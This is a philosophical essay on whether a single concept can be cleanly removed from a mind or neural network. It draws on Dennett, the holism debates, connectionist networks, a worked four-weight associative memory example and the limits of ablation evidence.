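The American philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a surgeon who adds something to a mind, whereas Lettvin's surgeon removed something. *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (Dennett, 1975) considers the idea that the brain stores beliefs as sentences in a neural code. The idea is attractive because it suggests that a neuroscientist could look up what someone believes when their behaviour doesn't reveal it. For example, an art critic called Sam praises his son's mediocre paintings, and nothing he ever says or does will reveal whether love has made him think they are good or he is lying out of loyalty.

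Anyone who can read such a code should also be able to write in it. Dennett therefore imagines a surgeon who adds one sentence to the brain of Tom, an only child: "I have an older brother living in Cleveland." The surgeon can do as much delicate rewiring as he likes. Later, in a bar, a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings, and Tom says he has an older brother in Cleveland. The friend asks for the brother's name.

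Dennett thinks one of two things will happen. Tom may be baffled by his own answer and take it back, since he has no older brother. In that case, whatever the surgeon put in disappears as soon as Tom thinks about it. Or Tom may say that he doesn't know the brother's name, deny knowing anything else about him, and calmly assert that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Here Tom produces the sentence but does not reason with it, and Dennett likens the brain writing to a tumour that makes people assent to things. Dennett says the surgeon has not given Tom a new belief in either case, and concludes that a surgeon could implant this belief only by implanting many others that fit with it, perhaps indefinitely many.

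A footnote adds Joan Straumanis's suggestion that Tom might unconsciously invent a set of supporting beliefs. Dennett retold the story years later in Big Think's *Why We Can’t Think Outside the Belief Box* and made this one of the main outcomes. The patient says that his brother is called Alfonso and drives a taxi. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, do make up answers like this. The patient would then have a belief about a brother, but the surgeon would also have caused him to form other related beliefs.

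Tom doesn't need many beliefs about a brother to believe that he has one. If a genealogist wrote to tell him that he had an older brother in Cleveland, he might believe it without knowing the man's name, job or face. But he would then stop believing that he was an only child, and he would probably ask his parents about it. The surgeon's sentence has neither of these effects, nor any other effect on Tom's beliefs, and adding a biography of the brother would not by itself change that.

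Removing a belief raises the opposite problem, because the evidence for it remains. If the surgeon deleted Tom's belief that he has a sister in Leeds but left his memories of her wedding and her number in his phone, Tom would soon work out again that he has a sister there. Removing the concept DOG from Anna's mind, by contrast, would also remove all her beliefs about dogs, leaving none to contradict anything or to rebuild the concept from directly. She would have only indirect evidence, such as the lead by the door, and might invent explanations for it, as the patient invented Alfonso.

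Dennett's argument therefore applies only in part to removing a concept. It gives a reason to doubt that anyone could put DOG into a mind without also putting in many beliefs about dogs. It gives much less reason to think that removing DOG would alter WOLF, which would still be connected to most of the same concepts and beliefs. Dennett himself goes further and endorses holism about belief, but his example of Tom's brother does not establish that every concept depends on every other.

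### Three claims that sound alike

Holists and their critics tend not to distinguish three claims that have very different consequences for the gun. Quine claimed that evidence is shared, so that anything Anna believes could bear on anything else she believes. Davidson's argument and the physics example support the claim that nobody can have one concept without having some others. Strict holism is a stronger claim than either: a concept's links to all the others fix its meaning, and any change in the links changes the meaning.

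Removing a concept need not change the meaning of others that share evidence with it. McClamrock describes someone who is drinking a brand of coffee that all the good people are boycotting. She infers that the friend who bought it isn't one of them, so perhaps she should ignore his advice to vote Republican. Coffee has become evidence about politics, but nobody would say that her concept of voting is now partly about coffee. In the same way, losing DOG would deprive Anna of some evidence about wolves without changing the meaning of WOLF. McClamrock, who does not accept holism about meaning, remarks that it is easy to move from shared evidence to holism, but that nothing forces anyone to.

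If having one concept requires having others, a concept can't be removed cleanly when one that remains requires it in particular. Perhaps FORCE requires MASS in this way, so that nobody could take MASS from a physicist and leave her FORCE. But a concept that requires only some others, and no particular ones, could survive the loss of one of them, just as a chess club needs members but is still the same club after one resigns.

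Only strict holism rules out every clean removal, and it needs both of its halves to do so. A student's final grade may depend on every question in the exam, yet she can lose a mark and still get a B. Meaning could likewise depend on all of Anna's links and stay the same when she loses one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* distinguish holism from the claim that meanings are unstable, and say that holism leads to instability only if meaning tracks use very closely, perhaps one to one. They add that the usual arguments for holism assume a tie between meaning and use, so a holist who wants to loosen that tie may have to find new arguments.

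### CAT with four links

Suppose that Anna's concept CAT has just four links, to ANIMAL, DOG, FUR and PET, and that these links determine its meaning. The gun removes DOG, so CAT now has three links.

Anna has also lost CAT, if we apply strict identity. Two sets are the same only if they have exactly the same members, so a set of three links can't be the same as a set of four. She now has a new concept, though she will no doubt still use the word "cat" for it. Even learning that cats purr would have given her a new concept, because it would have added a fifth link.

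A similarity measure gives a milder result. One simple measure divides the number of links CAT has both before and after the shot by the number of distinct links it has at either time. Here that is three divided by four, so CAT is three-quarters the same.

The figure depends heavily on how one counts and weights the links. If ANIMAL matters most to being a cat, a researcher might give that link a weight of 5 out of a total of 10, FUR and PET 2 each, and DOG 1. Removing DOG then leaves CAT 90 per cent the same, while removing ANIMAL leaves it 50 per cent the same. A real concept presumably has far more than four links. If CAT had 400 equal links, losing one would leave it 99.75 per cent the same.

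A holist faces a worse difficulty, because the surviving links lead to concepts that have also changed. Suppose all five concepts are linked to one another. Removing one then leaves each of the other four with three of its four links. Each of CAT's remaining links leads to a concept that is itself only three-quarters the same, so CAT is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 the same, or about 56 per cent. The same is true of ANIMAL, FUR and PET. Repeating the calculation with these new figures gives 27/64, or about 42 per cent, and after *n* rounds the result is (3/4)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero. With 400 links per concept the fall is slower, but (399/400)<sup>*n*</sup> also approaches zero.

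So a measure that was supposed to show that CAT survives ends up implying that nothing of it is left. A holist can avoid this result by giving a link some credit just for surviving. If half of a link's value depends on whether it survives and half on how similar the concept at the other end still is, the similarity *s* of each surviving concept satisfies *s* = 3/4 × (1/2 + *s*/2), which gives *s* = 0.6. But no fact about Anna obviously justifies weighting the two halves equally.

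### Whether two people can share a concept

Fodor and Lepore's main objection to strict holism is that it would stop any two people from sharing a concept. McClamrock gives the example of someone who learns that his Aunt Sally had polio as a girl. On a strict view, this changes the role that POLIO plays in his thinking, and so changes what he means by it. His doctor, who has never heard of Aunt Sally, must mean something else. The two of them could then never agree or disagree about polio. In *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, Margolis and Laurence (1998) call this instability perhaps the chief difficulty for holistic theories.

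The same problem arises within one person's reasoning. Block imagines someone who first accepts and later rejects a sentence saying that the sculptor Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon. Rejecting the sentence changes what he will infer from it, so on a strict view its meaning has changed since he accepted it. It is then hard to see how he could have considered whether to change his mind.

Fodor and Lepore also object that strict holism would make psychological laws impossible. A psychologist may want to say that the belief that one is in immediate danger causes a release of adrenalin. But if no two people have quite the same belief, "the belief" doesn't refer to anything. Block answers that psychology can use more general laws. One candidate is that anyone who wants a goal and believes an action is necessary for it will try to perform that action. This can be true even if no two people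 ever have the same goal. He compares the adrenalin law to the statement that large slippery rocks on mountain tops can damage cars on the road below, which is true enough but does not belong in a physics textbook.

This helps with laws but does not settle whether Anna's CAT survived the shot. To address that, Block and the philosopher Gilbert Harman propose replacing the choice between "same meaning" and "different meaning" with degrees of similarity. Block points to a precedent in how philosophers treat belief. Someone may be 99 per cent sure of each of a hundred independent claims but only about 37 per cent sure that they are all true. If she could only believe or disbelieve, she would seem to believe every claim and disbelieve that they are all true, a contradiction that degrees of belief avoid.

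But probability theory has rules for combining degrees of belief, while Block concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions along which meanings are similar or how those dimensions relate. Fodor and Lepore also object that similarity presupposes identity. The first calculation, which made CAT three-quarters the same, depended on the assumption that ANIMAL, FUR and PET meant the same before and after the shot. A strict holist denies this, and without that assumption the calculated similarity went to zero.

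Some holists therefore divide meaning in two. On a two-factor theory, which Block describes, one factor is holistic and inside the head, and the other is what the concept refers to. Translation and conversation rely mainly on reference, so Anna and her vet can both talk about cats, while explanations of behaviour rely mainly on the inner factor. If such a theory is right, removing DOG might change the inner factor of WOLF but not its reference. The atomist would then be right about reference and the holist about the inner factor.

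Brigandt (2004), in *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change*, accepts that all of a term's inferences help to determine its meaning but denies that every difference between them makes a different concept. Two people share a concept if their inferences are similar enough for the purpose of the comparison. In his example, early geneticists in Gregor Mendel's tradition agreed that genes explain patterns of inheritance but disagreed about what genes were. Some took them to be definite parts of a chromosome, and others thought they were physiological states of the cell or abstract entities. A philosopher comparing these geneticists with later molecular biologists can ignore the disagreement and credit them all with one concept. A historian who wants to know why different groups ran different experiments needs several concepts, because each group's idea of what a gene was influenced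 which experiments it ran.

Brigandt compares this to the study of dialects. Linguists have no general rule for where a dialect ends and a language begins, but they can state which features they are using in a given case and defend the choice. Once they have chosen, the boundaries are a matter of fact. Similarly, someone who needs Anna to keep away from wolves may count her WOLF as unchanged, while someone studying how she classifies animals may not. This is sensible, but the purpose has to be chosen before the shot. Otherwise, a careless experimenter could look at the results first and then pick the purpose that makes the removal look clean.

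### Which links count

Molecularists avoid this difficulty by holding that only a few of a concept's links fix its meaning. If BACHELOR depends only on its links to MAN and to never having married, two people can share the concept even if they disagree about whether bachelors dislike commitment. Removing MARRIAGE would then change BACHELOR, but removing COMMITMENT would not. This makes molecularism the easiest of the three views to test, provided that molecularists say in advance which links fix meaning.

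Fodor and Lepore doubt that any principled line separates the links that fix a concept's meaning from the rest. Some critics have concluded that, without such a line, all the links must fix it. Block calls this a fallacy. No principled line separates bald men from men with hair, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. He adds that the missing line is a problem for holists too. If only analytic links could fix meaning, and no links were analytic, then no links would fix meaning, which contradicts holism.

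Paul Boghossian, whose reply Brigandt reports, argues that there must be a line between differences that affect whether two words mean the same and differences that don't, even if nobody can draw it. Nearly everyone in the debate, including Fodor and Lepore, thinks there are facts about what words mean. If so, there is a fact about whether two words mean the same, and only some of the differences between them affect it. Boghossian may be right, but an experimenter deciding whether to worry about the link between CAT and DOG needs to know where the line is.

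Michael Devitt has suggested that the links that count are those that determine what a term refers to. Brigandt objects that these can change from one sentence to the next. The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. No such substance exists, so he often referred to nothing when he used the word. But when he described breathing "dephlogisticated air", he was referring to oxygen. Brigandt takes this to show that no short, fixed list of links settles the reference in every case. He admits that the argument is sketchy, and a molecularist could reply that the reference of DOG varies much less than that of "phlogiston".

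David Lewis avoided a fixed list by requiring most of the links but no particular one. If three inferences are closely tied to the meaning of "if", a concept counts as IF when it supports any two of them. In the toy example, a concept might count as CAT when it has any three of the four links. CAT would then survive the removal of DOG, but not the removal of both DOG and PET. Block warns that a looser rule may let in more than one concept, and this one does. HAMSTER also has links to ANIMAL, FUR and PET, so the rule would count it as a concept of cats. Adding MOUSE-CATCHER to the list and requiring four links out of five would exclude HAMSTER, but it would also reopen the argument about which links belong on the list.

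### Every change of mind

Some holists accept the odd consequences of their view. Block says that Quine and Davidson saw no clear difference between a change of meaning and a change of belief, and so rejected the question of whether two people disagree or are talking about different things. This position may be consistent, but it makes the gun useless as a test of holism. If every change of belief changes every concept, Anna gets a new WOLF when the gun removes DOG, but she also gets one when she hears that it will rain on Thursday. An experimenter could never find a concept that had stayed the same, in Anna or in anyone who had been left alone, so no result could count against the theory.

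A graded holism can be tested. It predicts that losing DOG will change WOLF more than TEASPOON, and that both will change more than concepts ordinarily drift in someone who has not lost DOG. To check this, an experimenter would have to choose a measure of similarity and a list of neighbouring concepts beforehand, then find out how Anna uses WOLF in tasks other than naming pictures. Researchers who delete concepts from language models already measure damage to neighbouring concepts in roughly this way. If WOLF changed no more than TEASPOON, a graded holist who had counted DOG among WOLF's most important links would be mistaken.

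## The view that no single part holds a concept

Atomists and holists disagree about what would happen to WOLF if the gun removed DOG, but both can assume that some part of Anna's brain holds DOG. Some researchers doubt this. They think the brain may store everything Anna knows in the same set of connections, so that no part belongs to DOG in particular. Zimmer compared this distributed storage to a football crowd, and Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave the classic account of it.

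Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory is distributed in a certain way, then people do not have beliefs.

### Henry's car keys

Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Most people would find this description sensible, and Ramsey and colleagues take this as evidence that common sense assumes a person can gain or lose a single belief by itself, given the necessary background. They grant that Henry couldn't have this belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators.

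Common sense also assumes that a person can use one belief in reasoning without using another that is also relevant. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel has closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, so he could infer from either fact that the butler is lying. If he does conclude this, we normally assume there is a fact about whether he reasoned from his belief about the hotel, the train or both.

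Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity. Beliefs are separate states, each one means something, and each can cause further beliefs and actions.

Many older models of memory fit these assumptions well. A semantic network, a kind of diagram that psychologists used in the 1970s, represents each proposition as an oval, with labelled links to the concepts involved. The oval for "cats have paws" links to CAT and PAWS. A modeller can erase that oval and its links without changing the rest of the diagram. A search through the network may also finish without reaching that oval, just as Clouseau may have reasoned without using any belief about the train.

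### Sixteen facts about dogs, cats and fish

To show a different kind of memory, Ramsey and colleagues built a small artificial neural network called Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Units pass activity forward through connections whose strengths are called weights. Each hidden or output unit also has a bias, a fixed number that makes it easier or harder to activate. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network has 68 weights and five biases.

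The researchers trained the network on 16 propositions, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"). They encoded each proposition as a pattern of ones and zeros on the input units, and an output near 1 meant "true". The training method, back-propagation, adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time to reduce the errors. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

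Nothing in the trained network corresponds to the proposition that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many weights and several hidden units, and the researchers say each of these also helps the network judge many other propositions. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether "dogs have fur" played a part in the network's answer to a question about cats.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on those 16 propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, anybody could point to the oval for the added proposition. Networks A and B differed in many places throughout, and none of those differences was the belief that fish have eggs. Further networks, trained on a few more or a few fewer propositions, would differ just as much. All of them would store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues say they would share no feature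 that a connectionist (a researcher who models the mind with such networks) could use in a general law. Common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as psychologically alike in some respect, but a connectionist would see only a mixed collection.

The comparison is weaker evidence about deletion than it seems. The researchers trained Network B on all 17 propositions instead of teaching Network A one more, so they did not measure how much of Network A would have to change to learn the proposition about fish eggs. Two networks can also do a task equally well with quite different internal representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied simple linear networks and found that the measured similarity between two hidden layers can gain or lose statistical significance as the weights move among solutions that all work. Among solutions with the smallest weights, the similarity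 stayed fixed. Some of the difference between Networks A and B may therefore come from which solution each happened to reach, rather than from the added proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues also made only a conditional claim. It covers models in which information is widely distributed and no hidden unit works as a symbol for anything, and which the modeller offers as a theory of thinking, not just of the wiring underneath. If the best theory of human memory turns out to be such a model, they argue, then beliefs, like phlogiston, do not exist. They thought it was too early to tell whether this would happen. They also knew that an opponent, starting from the premise that people plainly have beliefs, could reverse the argument and conclude that human memory cannot work like Network A. They expected Fodor to welcome the argument in that form.

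Gale and colleagues (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, found that local codes, with one unit for one thing, can emerge in ordinary feed-forward networks, the broad type that includes Network A, so training alone does not guarantee a distributed code. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, traced the units that large language models use in 46 tasks involving language and formal, social and physical reasoning. Tasks used overlapping units if they depend on the same brain network in people, and different units if they depend on different brain networks. But a domain such as social reasoning is much broader than DOG, and anyone trying to separate DOG from WOLF would be working within a single domain, where the units overlapped.

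### From beliefs to concepts

Ramsey and colleagues wrote about beliefs and said that the argument extends to desires and similar states. Applying it to concepts makes it a rather different argument.

If no single part of the brain holds a concept, that is a bigger problem for Fodor's theory than for common sense. People often forget where they put their keys, but we don't meet people who have lost the concept KEY and are otherwise fine. Learning that no single part of a friend's brain holds KEY would give us no reason to change what we say about that friend. But on Fodor's theory, a concept is a symbol that occurs in every thought about its object, so he would need to find the symbol.

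The target is also larger, because six of Network A's 16 propositions are about dogs. Four are true (that dogs have fur, paws, fleas and legs) and two are false (that they have scales and fins). Removing DOG requires affecting all six and leaving the other ten alone. The six can be inseparable from one another, as long as they can be separated from the propositions about cats and fish.

By this standard, Network A does have a removable part for DOG. Eight of its input units code for the animal, using codes the researchers chose by hand. Four units are on for each animal: two that are on for dogs, cats and fish alike, and two that are on for that animal only. If an experimenter set all eight weights leading out of the two dog units to zero, the answers about cats and fish would stay the same, because those units are off for cats and fish. The network would lose everything that distinguished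 dogs from an unspecified animal. It would still produce some answer to "Dogs have fur", possibly the right one, but it would give the same answer for any animal whose own units had been cut.

No such set of weights exists for the single belief that dogs have fur, because the dog units also serve five other propositions and the units that code for fur also serve other properties. So although its makers built Network A to show that beliefs have no separate parts, an experimenter can remove a concept from it more cleanly than a belief. This is only because of the codes they chose. If they had coded dogs, cats and fish with patterns that shared every unit, the experimenter could not have cut out one of these concepts without damaging the others.

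A network that handles whole sentences may have no fixed code for DOG. In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) defended distributed networks against Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's objection that such networks cannot combine concepts into structured thoughts. If one unit stands for Mary, one for John and one for hitting, "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" switch on the same three units. Chalmers answered that a distributed network need not represent a concept the same way each time. In a network built by Jeffrey Elman, a word affects the hidden units differently depending on its position in the sentence, and in a design by Paul Smolensky, a concept may be represented by entirely different units depending on what it combines with.

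This flexibility helps the network but makes a concept harder to remove. An experimenter could destroy the pattern for DOG in "the dog bit the postman" and leave the one in "the postman bit the dog". To remove the whole concept, she would have to find what all the patterns have in common, and Chalmers's argument would hold even if they had nothing in common.

### Could the parts be separable after all?

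Critics suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that Network A might store its propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. Similarly, a word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence over many memory addresses. Nobody could locate the sentence by looking at the addresses, but a programmer who knew which ones to change could delete it without affecting the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain a hidden code like this and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to the critics to find it.

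Some critics proposed looking for beliefs in patterns of activity instead of in units and weights. When "Dogs have fur" goes into Network A, each of the four hidden units reaches a particular level of activity. Those four levels define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, and the critics suggested that this point might be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues replied that patterns of activity are too brief to be beliefs. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. People also hold many beliefs at once, whereas the network has only one pattern of activity at a time.

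A more careful version identifies the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. The network has this disposition even when idle, just as sugar is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such dispositions last but said they cannot act separately. They saw no way to say that one of Network A's dispositions had contributed to an answer while another had not. By contrast, Clouseau's belief about the train might have contributed while his belief about the hotel did not.

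This proposal is more useful for removing concepts than it was in the debate about belief, because even if they are right about Clouseau, an experimenter may be able to stop a network from producing one pattern and then check the others. But an experimenter might find a distinct pattern for dogs that the rest of the network hardly uses. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* describes toy examples and artificial networks in which experimenters perturbed many units. The recorded activity of a unit was often a poor guide to what it contributed to the result, because later stages transform that activity.

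Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to Ramsey and colleagues' inference that, because no separate structure represents a proposition, its representation has no effects of its own. This follows only if a representation has to be a separate structure to have effects, and they do not argue for that. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as one thing with a distinct effect on the body, even though the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Likewise, a psychologist could treat a belief as one thing even if it is a scattered collection of weights in the network.

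She also doubts that beliefs come and go strictly one at a time. In her example, if Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he must also forget that he has unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, similarly argues that common sense treats beliefs as only partly separate. If they are right, Network A conflicts less with common sense than its makers thought.

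In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel say that Ramsey and colleagues assume that whenever the connections encoding one item are active, every other item encoded by the same connections is active too. Forster and Saidel offer a working counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one representation can come or go without the rest. A smaller memory, with only four weights, shows that an item can be both truly distributed and truly separable, which a sceptic may still doubt about Forster and Saidel's model.

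### A memory with four weights

The memory stores pairs. Each pair has a key, a list of numbers that serves as the cue, and a value, a list of numbers that the cue should bring back. To store a pair, we multiply every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a grid of products, and add this grid to what is already there. In symbols, the memory is

*M* = *v*<sub>1</sub>*k*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + *v*<sub>2</sub>*k*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

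where each *v* is a value, each *k* is a key and the T means that the key lies on its side, so that the product is a grid. To recall something, we multiply *M* by a key. All keys have length 1, meaning that the squares of their numbers add up to 1. The overlap between two keys is the cosine of the angle between them, which we get by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys at right angles.

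Let the key for DOG be (0.6, 0.8) and the key for CAT be (0.96, 0.28). Their overlap is 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.8. The first number in each value says whether the animal has fur and the second whether it barks, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. DOG's value is then (1, 1) and CAT's is (1, −1). Storing both gives these weights:

| Weight | DOG's share | CAT's share | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key number to fur | 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
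| Second key number to fur | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| First key number to barking | 0.6 | −0.96 | −0.36 |
| Second key number to barking | 0.8 | −0.28 | 0.52 |

DOG is spread across all four weights, and none of them stores DOG alone. Zeroing any one weight would damage both DOG and CAT, but subtracting DOG's share from all four leaves exactly CAT's share. Adding an item is just as simple, since it takes only one addition to each weight. This memory therefore avoids the problem critics saw in Network A, which they said would need massive retraining to learn one new fact, whereas Henry only has to hear where the keys are.

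The removal does change what the CAT key brings back. Before it, the key recalls CAT's own value plus 0.8 of DOG's, which comes to 1.8 for fur and −0.2 for barking. Afterwards it recalls 1 and −1. If the memory also held CAR, with a key that overlaps DOG's by only 0.1, removing DOG would change its recall by 0.1 of DOG's value:

| Cue | Overlap with DOG's key | Change in fur | Change in barking |
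|---|---|---|---|
| DOG | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| CAT | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| CAR | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The overlap caused interference for barking. Dogs bark and cats don't, so DOG's contribution almost cancelled the correct answer about cats, and removing it helped. Both animals have fur, so DOG's contribution strengthened the correct answer there. Even if nothing about cats had been stored, the CAT key would still recall 0.8 for fur, which is right, and 0.8 for barking, which is wrong. Similarly, Network A was trained on "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs", and it gave the right answer when tested on the second.

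The same overlap therefore produces both the useful guesses and the damage to other concepts when one is removed. If an engineer gave every concept a key at right angles to all the others, removing DOG would not affect the recall of any other concept, but nothing the memory had learned about dogs would help with an unfamiliar cat.

The calculation also makes the question about Clouseau meaningful. DOG contributed 0.8 of the 1.8 that the CAT key recalled for fur. An item with the key (0.8, −0.6) could also use all four weights, but DOG would contribute nothing to its recall, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. So two items can share every weight even when only one of them contributes to a given recall. Items spread over the same weights are therefore not necessarily always active together, even if those in Network A are.

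The removal looks less complete to a tester. The DOG key now recalls 0.8 for fur and −0.8 for barking, a weaker version of the cat pattern. Someone who used the key to check whether dogs have fur would get a positive result and might conclude that the removal had failed, although everything stored under DOG is gone. Making the DOG key recall nothing requires projecting out the key's whole direction, a stronger operation that would also remove part of what the memory holds about cats.

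CAT's stored share is unchanged, but its key now retrieves something different, so atomists and holists would still disagree about whether CAT is the same concept.

The experimenter could subtract DOG only because she knew its key and value. Someone with only the four totals could not work out the shares, since any number of other pairs would add up to the same totals. Nobody has a list of keys and values for a brain. Subtraction is harder still in a trained network, because its units usually pass each sum through a nonlinear function, so the contributions of different items no longer simply add. The memory shows that spreading a concept over many weights does not by itself make it inseparable, but DOG may be inseparable in Anna's brain for other reasons.

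### Which DOG to delete

The memory had one key and one value for DOG. Psychologists have found evidence that people use at least three kinds of knowledge to think about dogs, and some philosophers doubt that these form a single concept.

Edouard Machery takes this view furthest. According to Löhr's account of his argument in *Are concepts a natural kind?* (2023), psychologists use "concept of a dog" to mean the knowledge about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default (immediately and in any situation) when sorting things or reasoning about them. Machery thinks very different bodies of knowledge fit this description. A prototype records what dogs are typically like, exemplars are memories of particular dogs, and a theory covers causes and functions, such as why dogs pant or what makes a puppy grow into a dog.

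The mind also seems to use prototypes, exemplars and theories differently. With a prototype, it roughly counts an animal's typical features. With exemplars, a very close resemblance to one remembered dog counts for more than a moderate resemblance to most of them. With a theory, it looks for an explanation. If a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool with her clothes on, people conclude that she is drunk because that would explain it, not because she looks like a typical drunk. Machery concludes that "concept" covers at least three natural kinds, that psychologists have been confused by arguments over which kind concepts really are, and that they should drop the word. His position, called eliminativism about concepts, concerns the term as psychologists use it and leaves open whether thoughts have parts in the sense that interests Fodor.

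If he is right, nobody can simply set the gun to DOG. A shot that removed Anna's prototype might leave her slow to recognise an ordinary labrador she had never seen, but quick to recognise any dog that looked just like her neighbour's. A shot that removed her exemplars might do the reverse. If she lost only her theory, she might still sort most dogs by their looks but be unable to explain why a shaved and painted one is a dog.

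Daniel Weiskopf accepts much of the same evidence but keeps the word "concept". In *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content*, he defends pluralism, the view that a person typically has a family of concepts for one kind of thing. All of Anna's dog concepts refer to dogs, but they represent dogs in different ways, and she uses different ones for different tasks. In experiments by Lance Rips, people accepted that a bird might look, eat and reproduce like a large insect, provided it had bird parents or something else important in common with birds. They were using a different idea of a bird from the one that comes to mind when somebody mentions a robin.

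Weiskopf uses pluralism against an atomist argument he calls the subtraction strategy. Suppose Ada knows only that cancer is the disease her uncle had, and Beth knows only that smokers often get it. The atomist argues that both can think about cancer, so neither piece of knowledge can be the concept CANCER. The atomist then repeats this for any other piece of knowledge and concludes that the concept is a symbol with no structure. Weiskopf points out that whenever the atomist takes one piece away, another is still there. The examples show that no particular piece is necessary, but not that a person could have CANCER without knowing anything about cancer. Ada and Beth may have different concepts of the same disease.

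On this view, Anna loses the ability to think about dogs only if a shot hits the whole family. It might also have to hit more than one mental file, as with Pierre, who has two symbols for London. Weiskopf gives the example of someone who has a file on elephants and opens another on "heffalumps" without realising they are the same animals.

Hybrid theorists reply that Anna has one dog concept made up of all these kinds of knowledge. Löhr sees no reason to require, as Machery does, that a concept consist of knowledge people use by default. He notes that many leading psychologists now think the knowledge people draw on changes with the situation. He also disputes that the kind of content is what matters. Knowing that apples are typically red and round helps somebody spot an apple only if that knowledge becomes available at the right moment, which depends on how memory connects and retrieves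 it. Löhr, following Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez Manrique, calls this functional integration.

People often treat tomatoes, for example, as vegetables in the kitchen and as fruit when they think about botany. Machery takes such contradictions as evidence that the underlying bodies of knowledge are not coordinated. Löhr observes that people usually resolve the contradiction once they think about it, perhaps by deciding that tomatoes are fruit that shops keep with the vegetables. They can do this because they connect both pieces of knowledge to tomatoes, whereas nobody feels a need to reconcile their beliefs about gold with their beliefs about water.

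This is a good answer to the charge that the knowledge is merely a heap, but it leaves open how tightly the parts are connected, and the gun's effect depends on that. Christian Michel has proposed a model in which a single connected structure produces both the prototype effects and the theory-like reasoning, depending on which way the mind processes it, and a root node gives access to the whole. If something like this is true, one shot at the root could stop Anna from thinking about dogs in any way, though it might leave most of her knowledge intact and only cut off her access to it. If the links are looser, the gun would have to remove the parts one by one, and the remaining parts might help to restore what she had lost. For example, Anna might form a new prototype by thinking over the dogs she remembers.

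Löhr claims only that Machery has not given psychologists a good enough reason to abandon concepts. He allows that if tests showed someone's knowledge about tomatoes to be uncoordinated, that person might have two concepts of a tomato. The number of concepts could then differ from one person to another, and even from tomatoes to dogs. To find out what the gun has done to Anna, a tester would need to ask her about several sorts of dog. Löhr mentions a bulldog, a Komondor (a breed whose corded coat makes it look like a mop) and a dog so badly burned that only its DNA identifies it. If Anna fails with the bulldog but gives a sensible answer about the DNA, she has lost part of what she relied on to think about dogs, and the pluralist and the hybrid theorist will disagree about whether to call that part a concept.

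## What an ablation result proves and what it does not

Ablation shows that a part makes a difference to an ability, which nobody can learn just by recording the part's activity. But a part can make a difference to Y without representing Y. Suppose that a small stroke destroys one patch of Anna's cortex, and that afterwards she can't pick out the dog in any set of photographs, though she still talks, reads and lays the table correctly. A neurologist who concluded that the patch represented dogs would be arguing that "removing X abolished Y, so X represents Y". Researchers make the same argument about artificial networks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, points out that ablation resembles standard methods in neuroscience and that some researchers have suggested it as a gold standard of evidence.

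### A radio that howls

Taking the battery out of a phone makes its address book unreadable, but the battery didn't store the addresses. This is easy to recognize because the camera stops working too. It is harder to recognize when the missing part supplied something that only the failed task depends on heavily. Telling a dog from a fox requires finer perception of shape than telling a teaspoon from a plate. If the stroke slightly blurred Anna's perception of shape, she might fail with dogs and pass with cutlery, even though the patch never stored anything about dogs. Asking her about the burned dog and its DNA helps because that question doesn't depend on eyesight.

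Damage can also disturb parts that are still healthy. The British psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated this with a radio, an example he repeats in an interview for Web of Stories. If removing a component makes a radio howl, it doesn't follow that the component was there to suppress howling. The remaining parts now form a different system, so each of them works differently. Gregory thought that many neurologists made this mistake when they assumed that the lost tissue had been suppressing a symptom.

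If Anna came out of hospital calling every animal a dog, for example, it would be rash to conclude that she had lost a part of her brain that suppressed the concept of a dog. The same caution applies if she can no longer recognise dogs. The cells that represent dogs might be intact elsewhere but unable to function because the damaged area now sends them noise, or nothing. Gregory accepted that vision, memory and planning belong, very broadly, to different areas of the brain, but he doubted that anybody could work out what each part does by removing parts.

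Charles Gross, who later traced the history of Lettvin's joke, told a similar story on the first day of a neuroscience course, according to a recollection in *What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind*. Researchers pull a tube out of a radio, hear a whine and name the tube the whine centre. They throw that radio away, pull a capacitor out of a new one, hear a scratching sound and name the capacitor the scratch centre. They end up with a map of the radio but still don't understand it.

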